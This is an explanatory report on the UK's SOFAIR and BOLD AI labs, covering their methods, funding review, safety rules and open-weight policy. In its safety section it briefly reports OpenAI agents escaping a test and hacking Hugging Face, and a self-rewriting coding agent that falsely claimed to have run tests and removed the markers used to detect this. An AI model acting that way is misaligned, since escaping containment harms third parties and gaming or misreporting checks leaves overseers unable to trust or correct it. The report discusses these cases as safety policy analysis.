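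Nobody can calculate the full sum for a model with billions of weights, and storing ten models takes ten times as much memory as storing one, which is impractical on a laptop. Researchers therefore look for approximations that need less computation and memory. Yarin Gal specialises in this work, and the University of Oxford's *MPLS AI People* lists his field as Bayesian deep learning and uncertainty quantification. In 2016, Gal and Zoubin Ghahramani showed that running one network several times, with different parts randomly switched off, can roughly imitate a collection of models.

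Gal and colleagues applied a related idea to language models in a 2024 paper in *Nature*. Their method asks a model the same question several times and groups the answers by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as the same answer. It then measures how widely the answers are spread:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the share of answers in each group. If ten answers all mean Paris, H is zero. If they are split evenly between five cities, H is 2.3 and the model is probably guessing. The method cannot catch a mistake that the model makes every time. It also multiplies the computing needed. To reduce this, Gal's group trained a small classifier in a follow-up paper to estimate the spread from the model's internal calculations during a single answer.

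These papers are a promising starting point for SOFAIR because the less compute-intensive method can be added to an existing model and could work on modest hardware. They predate the lab, so they are not its results.

### Training on separate machines

Oxford says SOFAIR will also rethink distributed systems. It does not define the term, but the work is likely to include training a model on computers in different places. UKRI says BOLD has the similar aim of avoiding "vast centralised computing power", so the two labs may overlap here.

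In the usual method, each group of chips trains on different examples, and the groups combine their proposed changes to the weights after every step. For a 7-billion-parameter model, each group's changes take up 14 GB at 16 bits per parameter. Sending them once over a one-gigabit-per-second connection would take 112 seconds, which is far too long to repeat for each of the many thousands of steps in a training run.

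Google DeepMind's DiLoCo method, from 2023, lets each group train separately for hundreds of steps before they combine their changes. With 500 steps between exchanges, the same transfer would average about 0.2 seconds per step. In DeepMind's tests, eight groups matched the usual method while communicating 500 times less, although the largest model had only 400 million parameters. In 2024, a Cambridge team led by Nicholas Lane used a similar approach to train models of up to 7 billion parameters. Neither result came from SOFAIR, and the partners' announcements do not mention Lane.

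These methods reduce communication between sites, but not the memory each site needs. Every site normally holds a full copy of the model, so a collection of ordinary laptops could not train a large one. The methods are more useful for combining several university clusters, or perhaps the AIRR's machines in Bristol and Cambridge, though the different chips at those sites would make that harder.

### The testbed model

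SOFAIR is developing an open-source "multimodal frontier foundation model" as a testbed, according to the University of Oxford. A foundation model is a general model that people can adapt to many tasks, and a multimodal one handles more than one kind of data, such as text and images. Oxford says the lab will not build on existing foundation models, which suggests it will train this one from scratch.

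The model is very unlikely to be one of the most capable in the world, which is what "frontier model" usually means. If SOFAIR has the same computing allowance as BOLD, it will get about 2 million GPU hours a year. Meta reported that training Llama 3.1, a 2024 family of models that is now old, took 1.46 million GPU hours for the 8-billion-parameter version and 7 million for the 70-billion-parameter version, on chips similar to Isambard-AI's. SOFAIR could therefore train something like the smaller model with about three-quarters of its yearly allowance, but the larger one would take three and a half years' worth.

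Images would add to the computation required. Gemma 3 converts each image into 256 tokens, so a billion images would produce 256 billion tokens. That is almost twice the 140 billion text tokens recommended by the usual rule of thumb for a 7-billion-parameter model.

"Frontier" could more reasonably mean a model that uses the newest methods, or one that leads its size class. Leading its size class would still be difficult, because Google and Alibaba improve their small models by training them to imitate larger ones, and SOFAIR has no large model of its own. It could train its model to imitate somebody else's open-weight model, but that wouldn't fit well with its plan to start afresh.

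A testbed is meant to let researchers change one part of a model, keep everything else the same and measure the effect, so it does not have to lead any ranking. SOFAIR therefore needs a well-documented model that is cheap enough to retrain many times, ideally with its training data and intermediate versions available to other researchers. The Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, already publishes this kind of material for its OLMo models. SOFAIR could add most by doing the same for designs other than the standard transformer.

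### Recruitment and first results

SOFAIR has begun recruiting doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers. The students will make extended visits to the partner universities during their four years, according to the University of Oxford. These visits should help connect the lab's groups, since a student could, for example, learn about uncertainty in Oxford and language processing in Edinburgh. The postdoctoral researchers have less time. Edinburgh's posts last 14 months, which is short for designing a new architecture and testing it at several sizes.

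SOFAIR does not appear to have published any research results by early December 2026, less than six months after ministers announced it. UKRI said the autumn assessment would look for "early progress and robust plans", so the lab could pass without a finished model or a major paper.

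## What will the Oxford-led BOLD Lab work on?

The BOLD Lab, which studies how AI systems learn, plans to look for alternatives to backpropagation, the method used to train almost all current models. It will also work on AI that helps people do research and on robots that adapt quickly. The lab's leaders have already published work in all these areas. Their best-known alternative to backpropagation uses much less memory than backpropagation but has so far needed far more computing power to train a language model from scratch.

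### The people

The founding director is Jakob Foerster, an associate professor in Oxford's Department of Engineering Science. BOLD combines five existing research groups, according to the University of Oxford:

| Group | University | Leader | Main field |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAIR | Oxford | Jakob Foerster | Several AI agents learning together |
| WhiRL | Oxford | Shimon Whiteson | Reinforcement learning |
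| DARK | UCL | Tim Rocktäschel | Open-ended learning |
| LASP | UCL | Laura Toni | Machine learning and signal processing |
| AIRL | Imperial | Antoine Cully | Robots that adapt |

Another of the lab's leaders is Anisoara Calinescu, an Oxford computer scientist who has worked with Foerster on simulating financial markets. Most of the leaders specialise in systems that improve through trial and error, while several of SOFAIR's leading researchers work on probabilistic modelling, so the two labs differ more in their methods than in their universities.

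Rocktäschel has also led the open-ended learning team at Google DeepMind, where the selection panel's chair, Raia Hadsell, works. There is no evidence that this influenced the decision, but it gives UKRI more reason to explain how it handled conflicts of interest.

Kedar Pandya, EPSRC's executive director for strategy, called BOLD a "once-in-a-decade opportunity". That view may help explain why EPSRC funded a second lab, but the praise is unusually warm given that BOLD's next £22 million depends on an EPSRC review.

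### What open-ended learning means

An open-ended system keeps finding new things to learn instead of stopping once it has mastered a set task. Jeff Clune, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, describes the aim as AI that can learn and innovate endlessly, as natural evolution and human culture do.

Edward Hughes, Rocktäschel and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a more precise definition of open-endedness in 2024. They imagined an observer who watches a system's output and tries to predict what will come next. The system is open-ended if its output is both novel and learnable. "Novel" means that the observer finds later output harder to predict than earlier output. "Learnable" means that the observer's predictions improve after seeing more of the system's history. Random static on a television isn't learnable, because watching more of it doesn't help the observer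 predict it. A program that plays perfect noughts and crosses is learnable, but its play soon stops being novel.

Researchers often try to build open-ended systems by having one program set tasks while another learns to solve them. The first program chooses tasks slightly beyond the learner's current ability, so they get harder as the learner improves. But if a person has defined the range of possible tasks, progress stops once the learner masters them all. A general open-ended system therefore remains a research goal. It would also be hard to make safe, because nobody could list in advance everything it might learn.

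### How backpropagation works

Suppose a network has only two weights, w₁ = 3 and w₂ = 0.5. It multiplies its input by w₁ and then multiplies the result by w₂. If the input is 2, the intermediate result is 6 and the output is 3. If the correct output is 4, the squared error is 1.

Backpropagation starts at the output and works backwards. At each stage it calculates a slope, which is how quickly the error would change if that number increased slightly:

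- **Output:** 2 × (3 − 4) = −2
- **w₂:** −2 × 6 = −12
- **Intermediate result:** −2 × 0.5 = −1
- **w₁:** −1 × 2 = −2

Both weights have negative slopes, so increasing either one reduces the error. If the software moves each weight by a hundredth of its slope, w₂ rises to 0.62 and w₁ to 3.02. The output becomes 3.74, and the squared error falls from 1 to 0.07.

The slope for w₂ depends on the intermediate result, 6, so the software must keep that number until the backward pass reaches it. A large model produces billions of these intermediate results. In a typical 7-billion-parameter transformer, they take up roughly 18 GB for a single text of 4,096 tokens, on top of the about 112 GB that training needs for the weights and related numbers. Developers can discard the intermediate results and recalculate them later, but this takes up to a third more computation.

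Another drawback of backpropagation is that the backward pass takes about twice as much computation as running the model forwards. Backpropagation also needs a usable slope at every step, so it works badly with parts that change abruptly, such as whole-number arithmetic or a call to a separate calculator program. According to *Beyond Backprop*, a researcher's project page, the brain instead learns by adjusting each connection between cells using only the signals that reach that connection.

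It is still very hard to beat, because one backward pass gives the slope for every weight in the model, even if there are billions.

### Evolution strategies

Evolution strategies do without the backward pass. The software creates many slightly different versions of a model, scores each one and moves the weights towards the changes that scored best:

g ≈ (1/(Nσ)) Σ F(θ + σεᵢ) εᵢ

Here θ is the current set of weights, εᵢ is a random change, σ controls the size of the changes, F is the score and N is the number of versions. The result, g, estimates the direction in which the score rises fastest.

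Suppose a model's two weights are 1 and 2. The best values are 3 and 1, but the software does not know this. Each version loses points equal to the squared distance of each weight from its best value, so the current score is −5. With σ = 0.1, the software might try these four versions:

| Change (ε) | Weights | Score |
|---|---|---|
| +1, +1 | 1.1, 2.1 | −4.82 |
| −1, −1 | 0.9, 1.9 | −5.22 |
| +1, −1 | 1.1, 1.9 | −4.42 |
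| −1, +1 | 0.9, 2.1 | −5.62 |

The formula multiplies each score by the change that produced it:

First weight: (−4.82 + 5.22 − 4.42 + 5.62) / (4 × 0.1) = 4

Second weight: (−4.82 + 5.22 + 4.42 − 5.62) / (4 × 0.1) = −2

The first weight should therefore go up and the second should go down. Moving by a tenth of g changes them to 1.4 and 1.8, which improves the score from −5 to −3.2.

These estimates are exact only because the four changes balance one another. Real systems choose the changes at random, which makes the estimates noisy. The noise is a serious problem in a large model, because each trial produces only one score, however many weights the model has.

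The advantage is that the software does not have to store intermediate results or find slopes, and the work is easy to divide between many computers. Each computer can recreate the others' random changes from a shared starting number, so it only has to send its scores. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the computers send a few bytes per version instead of the 14 GB of weight changes they would exchange at each step of ordinary training. This suits BOLD's plan to explore more decentralised ways of developing AI, although every computer still needs enough memory for the whole model.

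### Evolution strategies for large models

*Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) introduced EGGROLL, a version of evolution strategies that is practical for models with billions of parameters. Foerster and Whiteson were two of the senior authors, and the team used Isambard-AI, the supercomputer that now serves BOLD.

Ordinary evolution strategies need a separate random change for every weight in every version. Most of a model's weights sit in large tables called matrices. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has 16.8 million weights, so each version needs 16.8 million random numbers for that matrix alone. EGGROLL builds the change E from two much smaller matrices, A and B:

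E = (1/√r) ABᵀ

The number r, called the rank, is the number of columns in A and B. With r = 1, EGGROLL needs only 8,192 random numbers for this matrix, about 2,000 times fewer. A GPU can also process all the versions together:

u(M + σE)ᵀ = uMᵀ + (σ/√r)(uB)Aᵀ

M is the shared matrix of weights and u is a version's input. The GPU calculates uMᵀ for every version in one efficient operation and then adds a correction for each, which takes little computation. A single change of this kind is very restricted, but the average of thousands can alter the matrix in any direction.

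For billion-parameter models, EGGROLL was about a hundred times faster than ordinary evolution strategies at testing many versions of a model. It reached 91% of the speed of simply running the model. Neither comparison shows that EGGROLL trains a model faster than backpropagation.

*EGGROLL, Unrolled* (Kaya and Hashemi, 2026) found that, under a simplified model of training, the shortcut adds only 0.098% to the random variation in the estimate for a matrix 4,096 weights wide. EGGROLL tests each change twice, once by adding it and once by subtracting it. The paper also introduced a version that tests each change only once. Given the same amount of time, this version did better than the original in 11 of 14 tests on models of up to 14 billion parameters and was not significantly worse in any.

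### Does EGGROLL need less computing power?

BOLD hopes to find training methods that use less computing power, memory and energy. EGGROLL provides good evidence that training can use less memory, but its results on computing power are mixed.

Sarkar and colleagues pretrained a small language model that used only 8-bit whole numbers, which backpropagation handles badly. They varied the number of versions of the model per step from 2 to 1,048,576. With the most versions, the error on unseen text was 3.40 bits per byte, lower than the 3.58 for a transformer with the same number of layers and the same width that they trained by backpropagation.

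The win is less impressive than it sounds, because the largest run took about 180 times as many GPU hours as the transformer. The researchers also trained the transformer with plain gradient descent, whereas developers normally use more sophisticated methods that work much better on transformers. And 3.40 bits per byte is a poor score, since the file-compression program gzip needs only about 2.9 for a standard sample of Wikipedia, though that is a different text. The experiment shows that pretraining without backpropagation is possible and suggests that extra computing can partly make up for a shortage of text, but it does not support the hope of cheaper pretraining.

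EGGROLL did much better at fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further. On Countdown, a set of arithmetic puzzles, it brought a 1.5-billion-parameter model to 35% accuracy. GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method that uses backpropagation, reached 23% on the same hardware in the same time. The team also fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model and tested it on problems from mathematics competitions:

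| Competition | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 13% | 30% |
| AIME 2025 | 7% | 33% |
| HMMT 2025 | 11% | 13% |

That run used 32 GPUs for 12 hours, or 384 GPU hours. BOLD could repeat it about 5,000 times a year with its public computing allocation.

These tests used RWKV models, which are recurrent and have a fixed-size memory, so each GPU has more room for testing different versions. In the Countdown test, one GPU could generate 1,024 answers at once with EGGROLL but only 64 with GRPO. When the team used Qwen models, which are transformers, EGGROLL and GRPO performed about equally well. EGGROLL's advantage may therefore depend on the model's design, which gives BOLD a good reason to work with SOFAIR on new designs.

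The method may be most useful for systems that backpropagation cannot easily train. *Gradient-Free Training of Spiking Neural Networks via Low-Rank Evolution Strategies* (2026) applies EGGROLL to networks whose artificial neurons communicate in pulses, as brain cells do. Because a neuron either sends a pulse or does not, its output does not change smoothly, as backpropagation requires.

### AI that works with people

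BOLD also wants to develop AI "co-scientists", which typically read existing research, suggest hypotheses, criticise and rank them, and propose experiments. Scientists choose which ideas to pursue and usually do any laboratory work themselves. Google introduced such a system in 2025. That year, Foerster and Jason Weston of Meta argued for AI that improves research together with people instead of on its own.

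An AI system trained only with copies of itself can be a poor partner for a person. Foerster and colleagues illustrated the problem in 2020 with a game in which two players each choose one of ten levers without communicating. They score only if they choose the same lever. Nine levers are worth 1 point each, and the tenth is worth 0.9.

Two copies of an AI that train together might settle on one of the nine levers that pay 1, such as the fourth, and score 1 every time. A new partner cannot tell that lever from the other eight and would match it at most one time in nine by guessing. The 0.9 lever is a better choice for two strangers because it is the only one with a different payoff. The researchers used this idea to train an AI for Hanabi, a cooperative card game. The resulting AI played better with people than one trained in the usual way.

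### DiscoGen

*Procedural Generation of Algorithm Discovery Tasks in Machine Learning* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced DiscoGen, a program that creates problems for AI research agents. In each problem, an agent must invent part of a machine-learning algorithm. Foerster and Whiteson supervised the project, which the team published before BOLD existed.

The existing collections that the team compared contain between 7 and 75 tasks, all made by hand. An agent that trains on so few can learn to do well on those tasks without getting better at research. DiscoGen can generate about 100 billion. A typical task has four stages:

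1. DiscoGen chooses a field, such as image classification, and the parts of the training code that the agent has to write.
2. The agent writes those parts, trains models with them on some practice datasets and uses the results to revise its code.
3. DiscoGen tests the finished algorithm on different datasets, which it has kept hidden from the agent.
4. Researchers, or an automatic system, use the score to improve the agent.

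In one example, the agent starts from files with no working code and designs a neural network and the function that measures its errors. It can practise on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, and Freeway, a video game about crossing a road. DiscoGen then tests the resulting algorithm on Pusher, a simulated robot arm, and Craftax, a survival game.

The number of possible tasks grows very quickly as the team adds options. For one field, it is:

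N = 2 × 3 × b × (2ᵐ − 1) × (3ᵈ − 2ᵈ⁺¹ + 1)

The agent can start from empty or working code, and its goal can be performance, speed or low energy use. Tasks also differ in the technical variant, the parts the agent writes and the datasets. A field with one variant, six possible parts and ten datasets has about 21.5 million tasks, but many differ only slightly, so the total overstates their variety.

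Algorithms often performed worse on the hidden datasets than on the practice datasets. The team also used DiscoGen to improve the written instructions it gave an agent. Instructions refined on a wider range of tasks worked better, even in fields the researchers had left out of those tasks.

Goldie and colleagues scored algorithms only on performance because they lacked the resources to also measure speed and energy use. Those measures are more relevant to BOLD's aim of cheaper AI, and the lab's larger computing allocation may let it measure both. DiscoGen also leaves all of the invention to the agent, so it is more a step towards automated research than towards research that people and AI do together.

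### Robots that adapt with little data

A robot cannot learn from millions of real attempts as easily as a program can, because each attempt takes time and wears down its parts. In 2015, Cully, Clune, Danesh Tarapore and Jean-Baptiste Mouret published a method that moves most of the practice into a simulation. It uses a quality-diversity algorithm, which looks for many different good solutions instead of a single best one.

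The researchers described each way a six-legged robot could walk by six numbers, the share of time each foot spent on the ground. They divided the possible combinations into a grid and ran tens of millions of simulated trials, saving the fastest walk for each cell. This produced about 13,000 ways to walk, including many that hardly used one of the legs.

When the robot is damaged, it tries the walk with the best predicted speed and measures how fast it really moves. Suppose the prediction is 30 cm a second but the robot manages only 5, because the walk depends on a broken leg. The software lowers its predictions for similar walks and chooses the next one, x, that has the highest value of:

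μ(x) + κs(x)

Here μ is the corrected prediction, s is its uncertainty and κ sets how readily the robot tries uncertain options. The robot stops searching once it has found a walk nearly as fast as the best remaining prediction. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning via Quality Diversity, Open-Ended and AI-Generating Algorithms* (Clune, 2023) reports that robots can adapt to damage in one or two minutes this way.

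The robot needs so little data only because a computer did so much work beforehand, and the method fails if none of the saved walks suits the new situation. BOLD wants robots to learn and adapt with limited data and small onboard computers, which is harder than choosing from a prepared list. Evolution strategies might help. A robot's computer may have enough memory to run a model but not to store everything that backpropagation needs. It could still test small changes to the model's weights.

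### Running five groups as one lab

The professors will combine their groups and run BOLD as a single organisation, according to the University of Oxford. Samson Donick, a doctoral student who helped to find industry partners, says that the lab will test many early ideas quickly and scale up the most promising. BOLD has not published a detailed plan for this, but its 3 million public GPU hours for the first 18 months could, for example, pay for three rounds:

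| Round | Ideas | GPU hours per idea | Total GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10,000 | 1 million |
| 2 | 10 | 100,000 | 1 million |
| 3 | 1 | 1 million | 1 million |

At the efficiency assumed earlier for standard models, 10,000 hours would be enough to train a 7-billion-parameter model about twice, and 1 million hours would be enough to train a 70-billion-parameter model about twice.

EGGROLL did badly at pretraining with only two versions per step and beat the transformer only with a large enough number of versions, so a quick, small trial would probably have eliminated it. BOLD will need to pursue some ideas for theoretical reasons even when their first results are poor.

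In its first phase, the lab plans to recruit 12 fellows and 18 doctoral students. The three universities will share the fellows' posts between them. Each fellow is supposed to set their own research direction, supervise junior researchers and help to manage the lab. These duties could conflict, because fellows with independent programmes will compete for the same GPUs while deciding together which projects should get them.

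### What have the companies promised?

The lab's partners have offered very different kinds of support, and most have not published an amount:

| Company | Support | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Iconic and Lendable | Funding for student posts | Under way, amount not public |
| Nvidia | Grants, computing and engineering help for the existing groups | Already provided, with an intention to continue |
| AMD | Up to £5 million of computing over 18 months | Under discussion |
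| Nscale and Era4 | Named as collaborators | No specific contribution announced |
| Hudson River Trading | Spoke at the launch festival | No specific contribution announced |
| XTX Markets | Existing donor to the university | No specific contribution to BOLD announced |

AMD's offer is the largest with a published figure, but it is not a firm commitment. AMD (2026) announced on 12 August that it had signed a memorandum of understanding with Oxford, under which it "would explore" providing the computing. Elsewhere in the announcement, it said it "would provide" up to £5 million. ITPro's headline, *AMD pledges support for Oxford frontier AI research lab*, makes the offer sound more definite than it is.

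The support could come from AMD's own machines, cloud providers, donated hardware or "public-sector partnerships", a term AMD did not explain. If these partnerships include time on publicly funded computers with AMD chips, such as Zenith, some of the £5 million might not add to what the government already provides.

If the full amount arrived, it would buy about 1.6 million GPU hours at the government's price of £3.10 an hour, more than half of BOLD's public allocation for the same period. Together, the two would keep about 350 GPUs running constantly, about 7% of the 5,000 H100-equivalent chips that the University of Oxford hopes BOLD will reach with government and industry support. The rest has no published source. Nscale could supply it, since it sells AI computing on a large scale and has agreed to provide at least $3.5 billion worth to the robot maker Figure (Dina, 2026, *Nscale Figure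 deal*). But BOLD would need the computing free or at a steep discount, because 5,000 GPUs at £3.10 an hour would cost about £136 million a year, more than four times the lab's maximum grant for all six years.

### Hiring and first results

Applications for the fellowships closed on 15 September 2026. Anyone hired in that round would have had little time to contribute before the autumn assessment, so EPSRC has to judge BOLD mainly on its plans and on what the five groups had already achieved. The lab does not appear to have published any results of its own by early December.

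## What must the labs do to keep their funding?

SOFAIR and BOLD must each pass EPSRC's stage gate to receive up to £22 million on top of their first £8 million or so. They must also report regularly, bring in outside money and publish as much of their work as they can. EPSRC's published safety requirements are general and do not include testing a model for dangerous capabilities before releasing it.

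### The stage gate

In its March call, UKRI planned the review around a start date of 1 May. About six months later, the lab would submit a full proposal for a five-year research grant. An expert panel would interview the team, and EPSRC would aim to confirm the outcome by the start of February 2027. The new grant would begin on 1 May 2027.

It is unclear whether these dates still apply. When it announced the two labs in June, UKRI mentioned an assessment in autumn 2026 but no other dates. The government left the review out of its press release, *UK backs new AI labs to make technology cheaper, more reliable*. As of early December, there appears to be no public result or revised timetable.

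BOLD's first grant seems to have started in mid-June, so a proposal six months later would be due in mid-December. The original early November deadline would have given BOLD only four and a half months to prepare.

EPSRC has some room for delay, because BOLD's first grant apparently runs until December 2027, seven months after the planned start of the later grant. A late decision would be harder on the staff, because researchers with contracts of 12 or 14 months are likely to start looking for other jobs well before their contracts end.

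### What can the panel judge so early?

The panel will have very little new research to judge. The University of Oxford wants BOLD's fellows to help set the lab's strategic and scientific direction, but a fellow with a three-month notice period could not have started before mid-December, so BOLD may have to submit its five-year plan before many of the fellows arrive.

Peer review takes time too. ICLR, one of the main AI conferences, usually stops accepting papers in late September and announces its decisions in January. Even a paper that a lab wrote in its first three months would probably still be under review when the proposal was due.

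The panel can more usefully check whether each lab has hired people, brought its groups together, found partners and started using its computing time. BOLD, for example, would have used about 1 million of its 3 million GPU hours by mid-December if it spread them evenly. UKRI also told the lab to work with EPSRC in the first six months on a "theory of change", an account of how its activities should produce the results it wants. If that account is good, later reviewers could check the lab's progress against it.

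EPSRC has not published a pass mark. It has not said whether a lab could pass with a smaller grant, or whether a failed lab's money could go to the other lab. Both labs will probably pass, perhaps with conditions. EPSRC chose them only months ago, and one of its directors has publicly praised BOLD. Rejecting a lab would also leave at least ten doctoral students with four years of funding but without most of the research programme they had joined.

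A lenient review could be reasonable, because demanding results after six months would encourage the labs to choose safe projects, contrary to the programme's purpose. But leniency would also mean that the stage gate mainly tests whether the labs are well organised, and that nobody formally judges their ideas until about 2029.

### Reporting and oversight

UKRI set out these duties in the call:

| When | What the lab must do |
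|---|---|
| Monthly, until the stage gate | Meet EPSRC and DSIT |
| Quarterly, once running | Convene an independent advisory board |
| Every six months | Report its main outputs and outcomes |
| Every year | Report on progress, impact, plans and spending |
| Probably in years three and five | Undergo a wider review |
| At the end | Submit a final report |

EPSRC also gets a place on the lab's leadership board, and a UKRI officer stays in regular contact. This should help EPSRC notice problems early, but it means that EPSRC helps lead the lab it assesses. The "independent" advisory board has to include people from industry, academia and DSIT, so it seems to be independent of the lab's management but not of the government.

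UKRI did not say whether the later reviews could stop a lab's funding. The year-three review would fall around 2029, when there should be enough research to judge and enough money left for a change of plan to matter. By year five the lab would have only about a year left, so that review would be more useful for deciding whether to fund a successor.

The abolition of DSIT also leaves a gap on the advisory board. The business ministry, BIST, may fill it, but the AI Security Institute, the part of government that knows most about testing advanced models, has moved to the Cabinet Office. The board may have nobody from the institute unless the Cabinet Office also takes part.

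### How much outside money do the labs need?

UKRI expects "substantial match funding and resource" from companies and other partners over the life of the programme. Partners can give cash or help in kind, for example by endowing a professorship, adding to an academic's salary or hosting researchers in their own facilities. UKRI did not set an amount, but it expects each lab to name formal partners at the stage gate, so BOLD will have to show how many of its early offers have become firm commitments.

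By the end of the award, each lab should also be moving towards "sustainability". UKRI did not define the term, but it presumably means carrying on without this grant. The later grant and the universities' share would pay for research costing about £5.5 million a year, and each lab's free computing is probably worth about another £6 million a year at the government's price. To stay the same size after 2032, a lab would therefore need nearly £12 million a year. An endowment that paid out 4% a year would have to be close to £300 million to provide that.

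Companies are unlikely to provide that much. UKRI wants the labs to study ideas that companies consider too early or too risky, and to publish the results, which companies can use for free. Chip makers have a clearer reason to help because they benefit when researchers write software for their hardware. Other companies may pay to meet promising students or to influence what the labs study. That influence could be a problem, since UKRI wants partners to keep the labs aware of "commercial needs and priorities" but also wants the labs to work on what industry neglects.

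The government set up the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for AI and data science, in 2015, and nine years later it still needed a £100 million grant from EPSRC for the following five years. SOFAIR and BOLD will probably also need more public money to continue at their present size.

### Ethics, security and safety

Bidders had to consider misuse and accidental harm in their 500-word answers on ethics, and explain how they would manage these risks throughout the project. The labs must now build "responsible innovation" into all their work, and consider bias, privacy, security and ethics "where appropriate".

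The rules on research security are more specific. UKRI expects the organisations it funds to check foreign partners before working with them. The labs must also contact the authorities if concerns arise under the National Security and Investment Act, which lets ministers block purchases of sensitive companies and technology. In 2022, ministers used the Act to stop the University of Manchester from licensing vision-sensing technology to a Chinese company. But the Act covers who gains control of a technology, so it would probably be of little use once a lab had published its work openly.

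UKRI did not ask the labs to test models before release for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. It also did not ask them to limit what experimental AI agents can reach on the internet, report safety incidents, or have a member of staff responsible for safety. It did require a paid post for equality, diversity and inclusion. The labs' actual terms may be stricter, but EPSRC does not appear to have published them.

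Neither lab appears to have published a safety policy. The University of Oxford wants BOLD's systems to work "safely and effectively in the real world", and it has experts in AI safety and ethics who could help write one. The policy would need to set out who can delay or stop a release. ELLIS says BOLD is offering its fellows "full academic freedom", so it would be better to agree on this before a dispute arises.

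The government relies on voluntary testing for the most advanced models too. Narayan told Parliament in October 2025 that the AI Security Institute had tested over 30 models in voluntary collaboration with developers, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, then asked Narayan in the committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026) whether voluntary commitments were still enough.

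In November, another group of MPs, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, listed ten gaps in British AI safeguards in *Guardrails for growth* (2026). The gaps include safety evidence before release, controls on training and containment, and stronger safeguards for irreversible releases. Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, has since rejected a law requiring independent tests. He argued that most frontier AI comes from the United States and China, and that Britain could lose access to it by regulating alone, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026).

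That argument does not apply to SOFAIR or BOLD. EPSRC could require a test in the terms of the five-year grants without a new law, and no foreign company would have a reason to withdraw its products from Britain. The test could be brief for small models and more thorough for larger ones or for agents that act on the internet. The stage gate is the best time to add this condition, since EPSRC has to write new grant terms then.

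### Should the labs publish their models' weights?

UKRI asked for a commitment to make "data, code, and implementation as open as possible". It did not mention model weights, so BOLD's promise to publish them goes beyond what the wording required. "As open as possible" also allows exceptions, but UKRI did not say what would justify one or who would decide.

Publishing weights lets other researchers check a lab's results and look for faults that its own staff missed. A hospital could also run the model on its own computers without sending patients' records to a company. Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* (2023) argues more broadly that openness is essential for safety and accountability, and warns that hasty regulation could concentrate power. In *Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI* (2024), Foerster and colleagues similarly argue that the benefits of open-source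 models outweigh their risks overall.

The government also favours openness. In June, Narayan announced funded computer access for open-source developers, as Saran reported in *Government aims to make UK top spot for open source AI* (2026).

The main objection is that nobody can take the weights back. A company that finds a dangerous fault in a private model can correct the fault or switch the model off, but people who have downloaded a model can keep using the faulty version. They can also remove its safeguards. In 2023, Pranav Gade and colleagues showed that further training costing less than $200 could undo most of the safety training in a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model without making it noticeably less capable.

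*Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, proposes as a compromise that developers assess each model's risks and publish its weights only if they have credible evidence that they can control those risks. The report also found that developers and countries share no standard for deciding when to release an advanced model openly, so SOFAIR and BOLD would have to write their own or adopt one developer's.

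There is a strong case for publishing the models the labs are likely to train in the next few years. A year's public computing is less than a third of the amount needed to reach the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Much more capable open-weight models are already available, so a small British model would add little to what a malicious user can do. Specialised models could be an exception, since a small model trained on biological data, for example, might be dangerous without being generally capable.

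A new training method could matter more than any of the labs' models. If BOLD found a way to train models with a tenth of the computing power, publishing it would help small companies and universities, but it would also help anyone trying to build a dangerous model cheaply. Rules based on the amount of computing used, like the EU's threshold, would then miss some capable models. But if BOLD kept the method secret, outside researchers couldn't study its risks, and a company might discover it anyway. Neither UKRI's published terms nor the labs' announcements cover this case.

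Because SOFAIR plans to train a model from scratch, it could make the model safer by filtering dangerous material out of the training data before it publishes any weights. In 2025, Kyle O'Brien, SOFAIR member Yarin Gal and colleagues removed text about dangerous biology from the training data of 6.9-billion-parameter models. The models were then hard to retrain for harmful purposes, even with 300 million tokens of relevant text, and they did just as well on unrelated tasks. Filtering is only a partial protection, because the models could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt.

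### Is open-ended learning safe?

BOLD's work on open-ended learning raises a different problem, because an open-ended system is supposed to produce things its designers did not expect. In 2020, Adrien Ecoffet, Jeff Clune and Joel Lehman described this as a tension between control and creativity. Tight limits make a system easier to predict but may also prevent the discoveries it was built to make. In 2025, Ivaxi Sheth and colleagues argued that researchers had paid too little attention to these risks. A system that sets its own tasks could gradually drift from its designers' aims, and each new result could influence many later ones.

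The Darwin Gödel Machine, a 2025 project that Clune worked on, gives a small example. It is a programming agent that repeatedly rewrites its own code and keeps the versions that score well. One version falsely reported that it had run its tests. When the researchers asked the system to fix this kind of behaviour, it sometimes removed the markers they used to detect it, which raised its score without solving the problem.

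The same example supports the researchers who think the risks are manageable. They ran the system in an isolated environment and recorded every change, so they could find out what had happened. Hughes, Rocktäschel and colleagues, who defined open-endedness as output that is both novel and learnable, also expect safety to become an important part of the field. Their definition is somewhat reassuring, because a system whose output no person could learn to follow would no longer be open-ended from a human point of view. But the definition would not stop anyone from building such a system, and output that people can follow can still be dangerous.

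BOLD's emphasis on AI that works with people could help, because a scientist who chooses which ideas to pursue can also reject some. This becomes less effective once the system produces more ideas than anyone has time to read. For now, the risk from published open-ended systems is probably low, since most work in simulations or on narrow sets of tasks. The risk would grow if BOLD built a more general one.

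Testing such a system only before release would not be enough, because it keeps learning and may behave differently a month later. BOLD would need to repeat the tests as the system changed and limit what the system could do between tests. If BOLD published the weights, it could not do either for copies that other people ran.

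## Is the budget large enough to matter?

SOFAIR and BOLD have enough money to invent a method that large AI companies adopt, because several important methods cost little to develop. Neither can match those companies' computing power or pay. The pay gap may be the more serious problem, since investors have recently given new AI labs in London hundreds of millions of pounds each to hire the same kind of researcher.

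### What do the AI companies spend?

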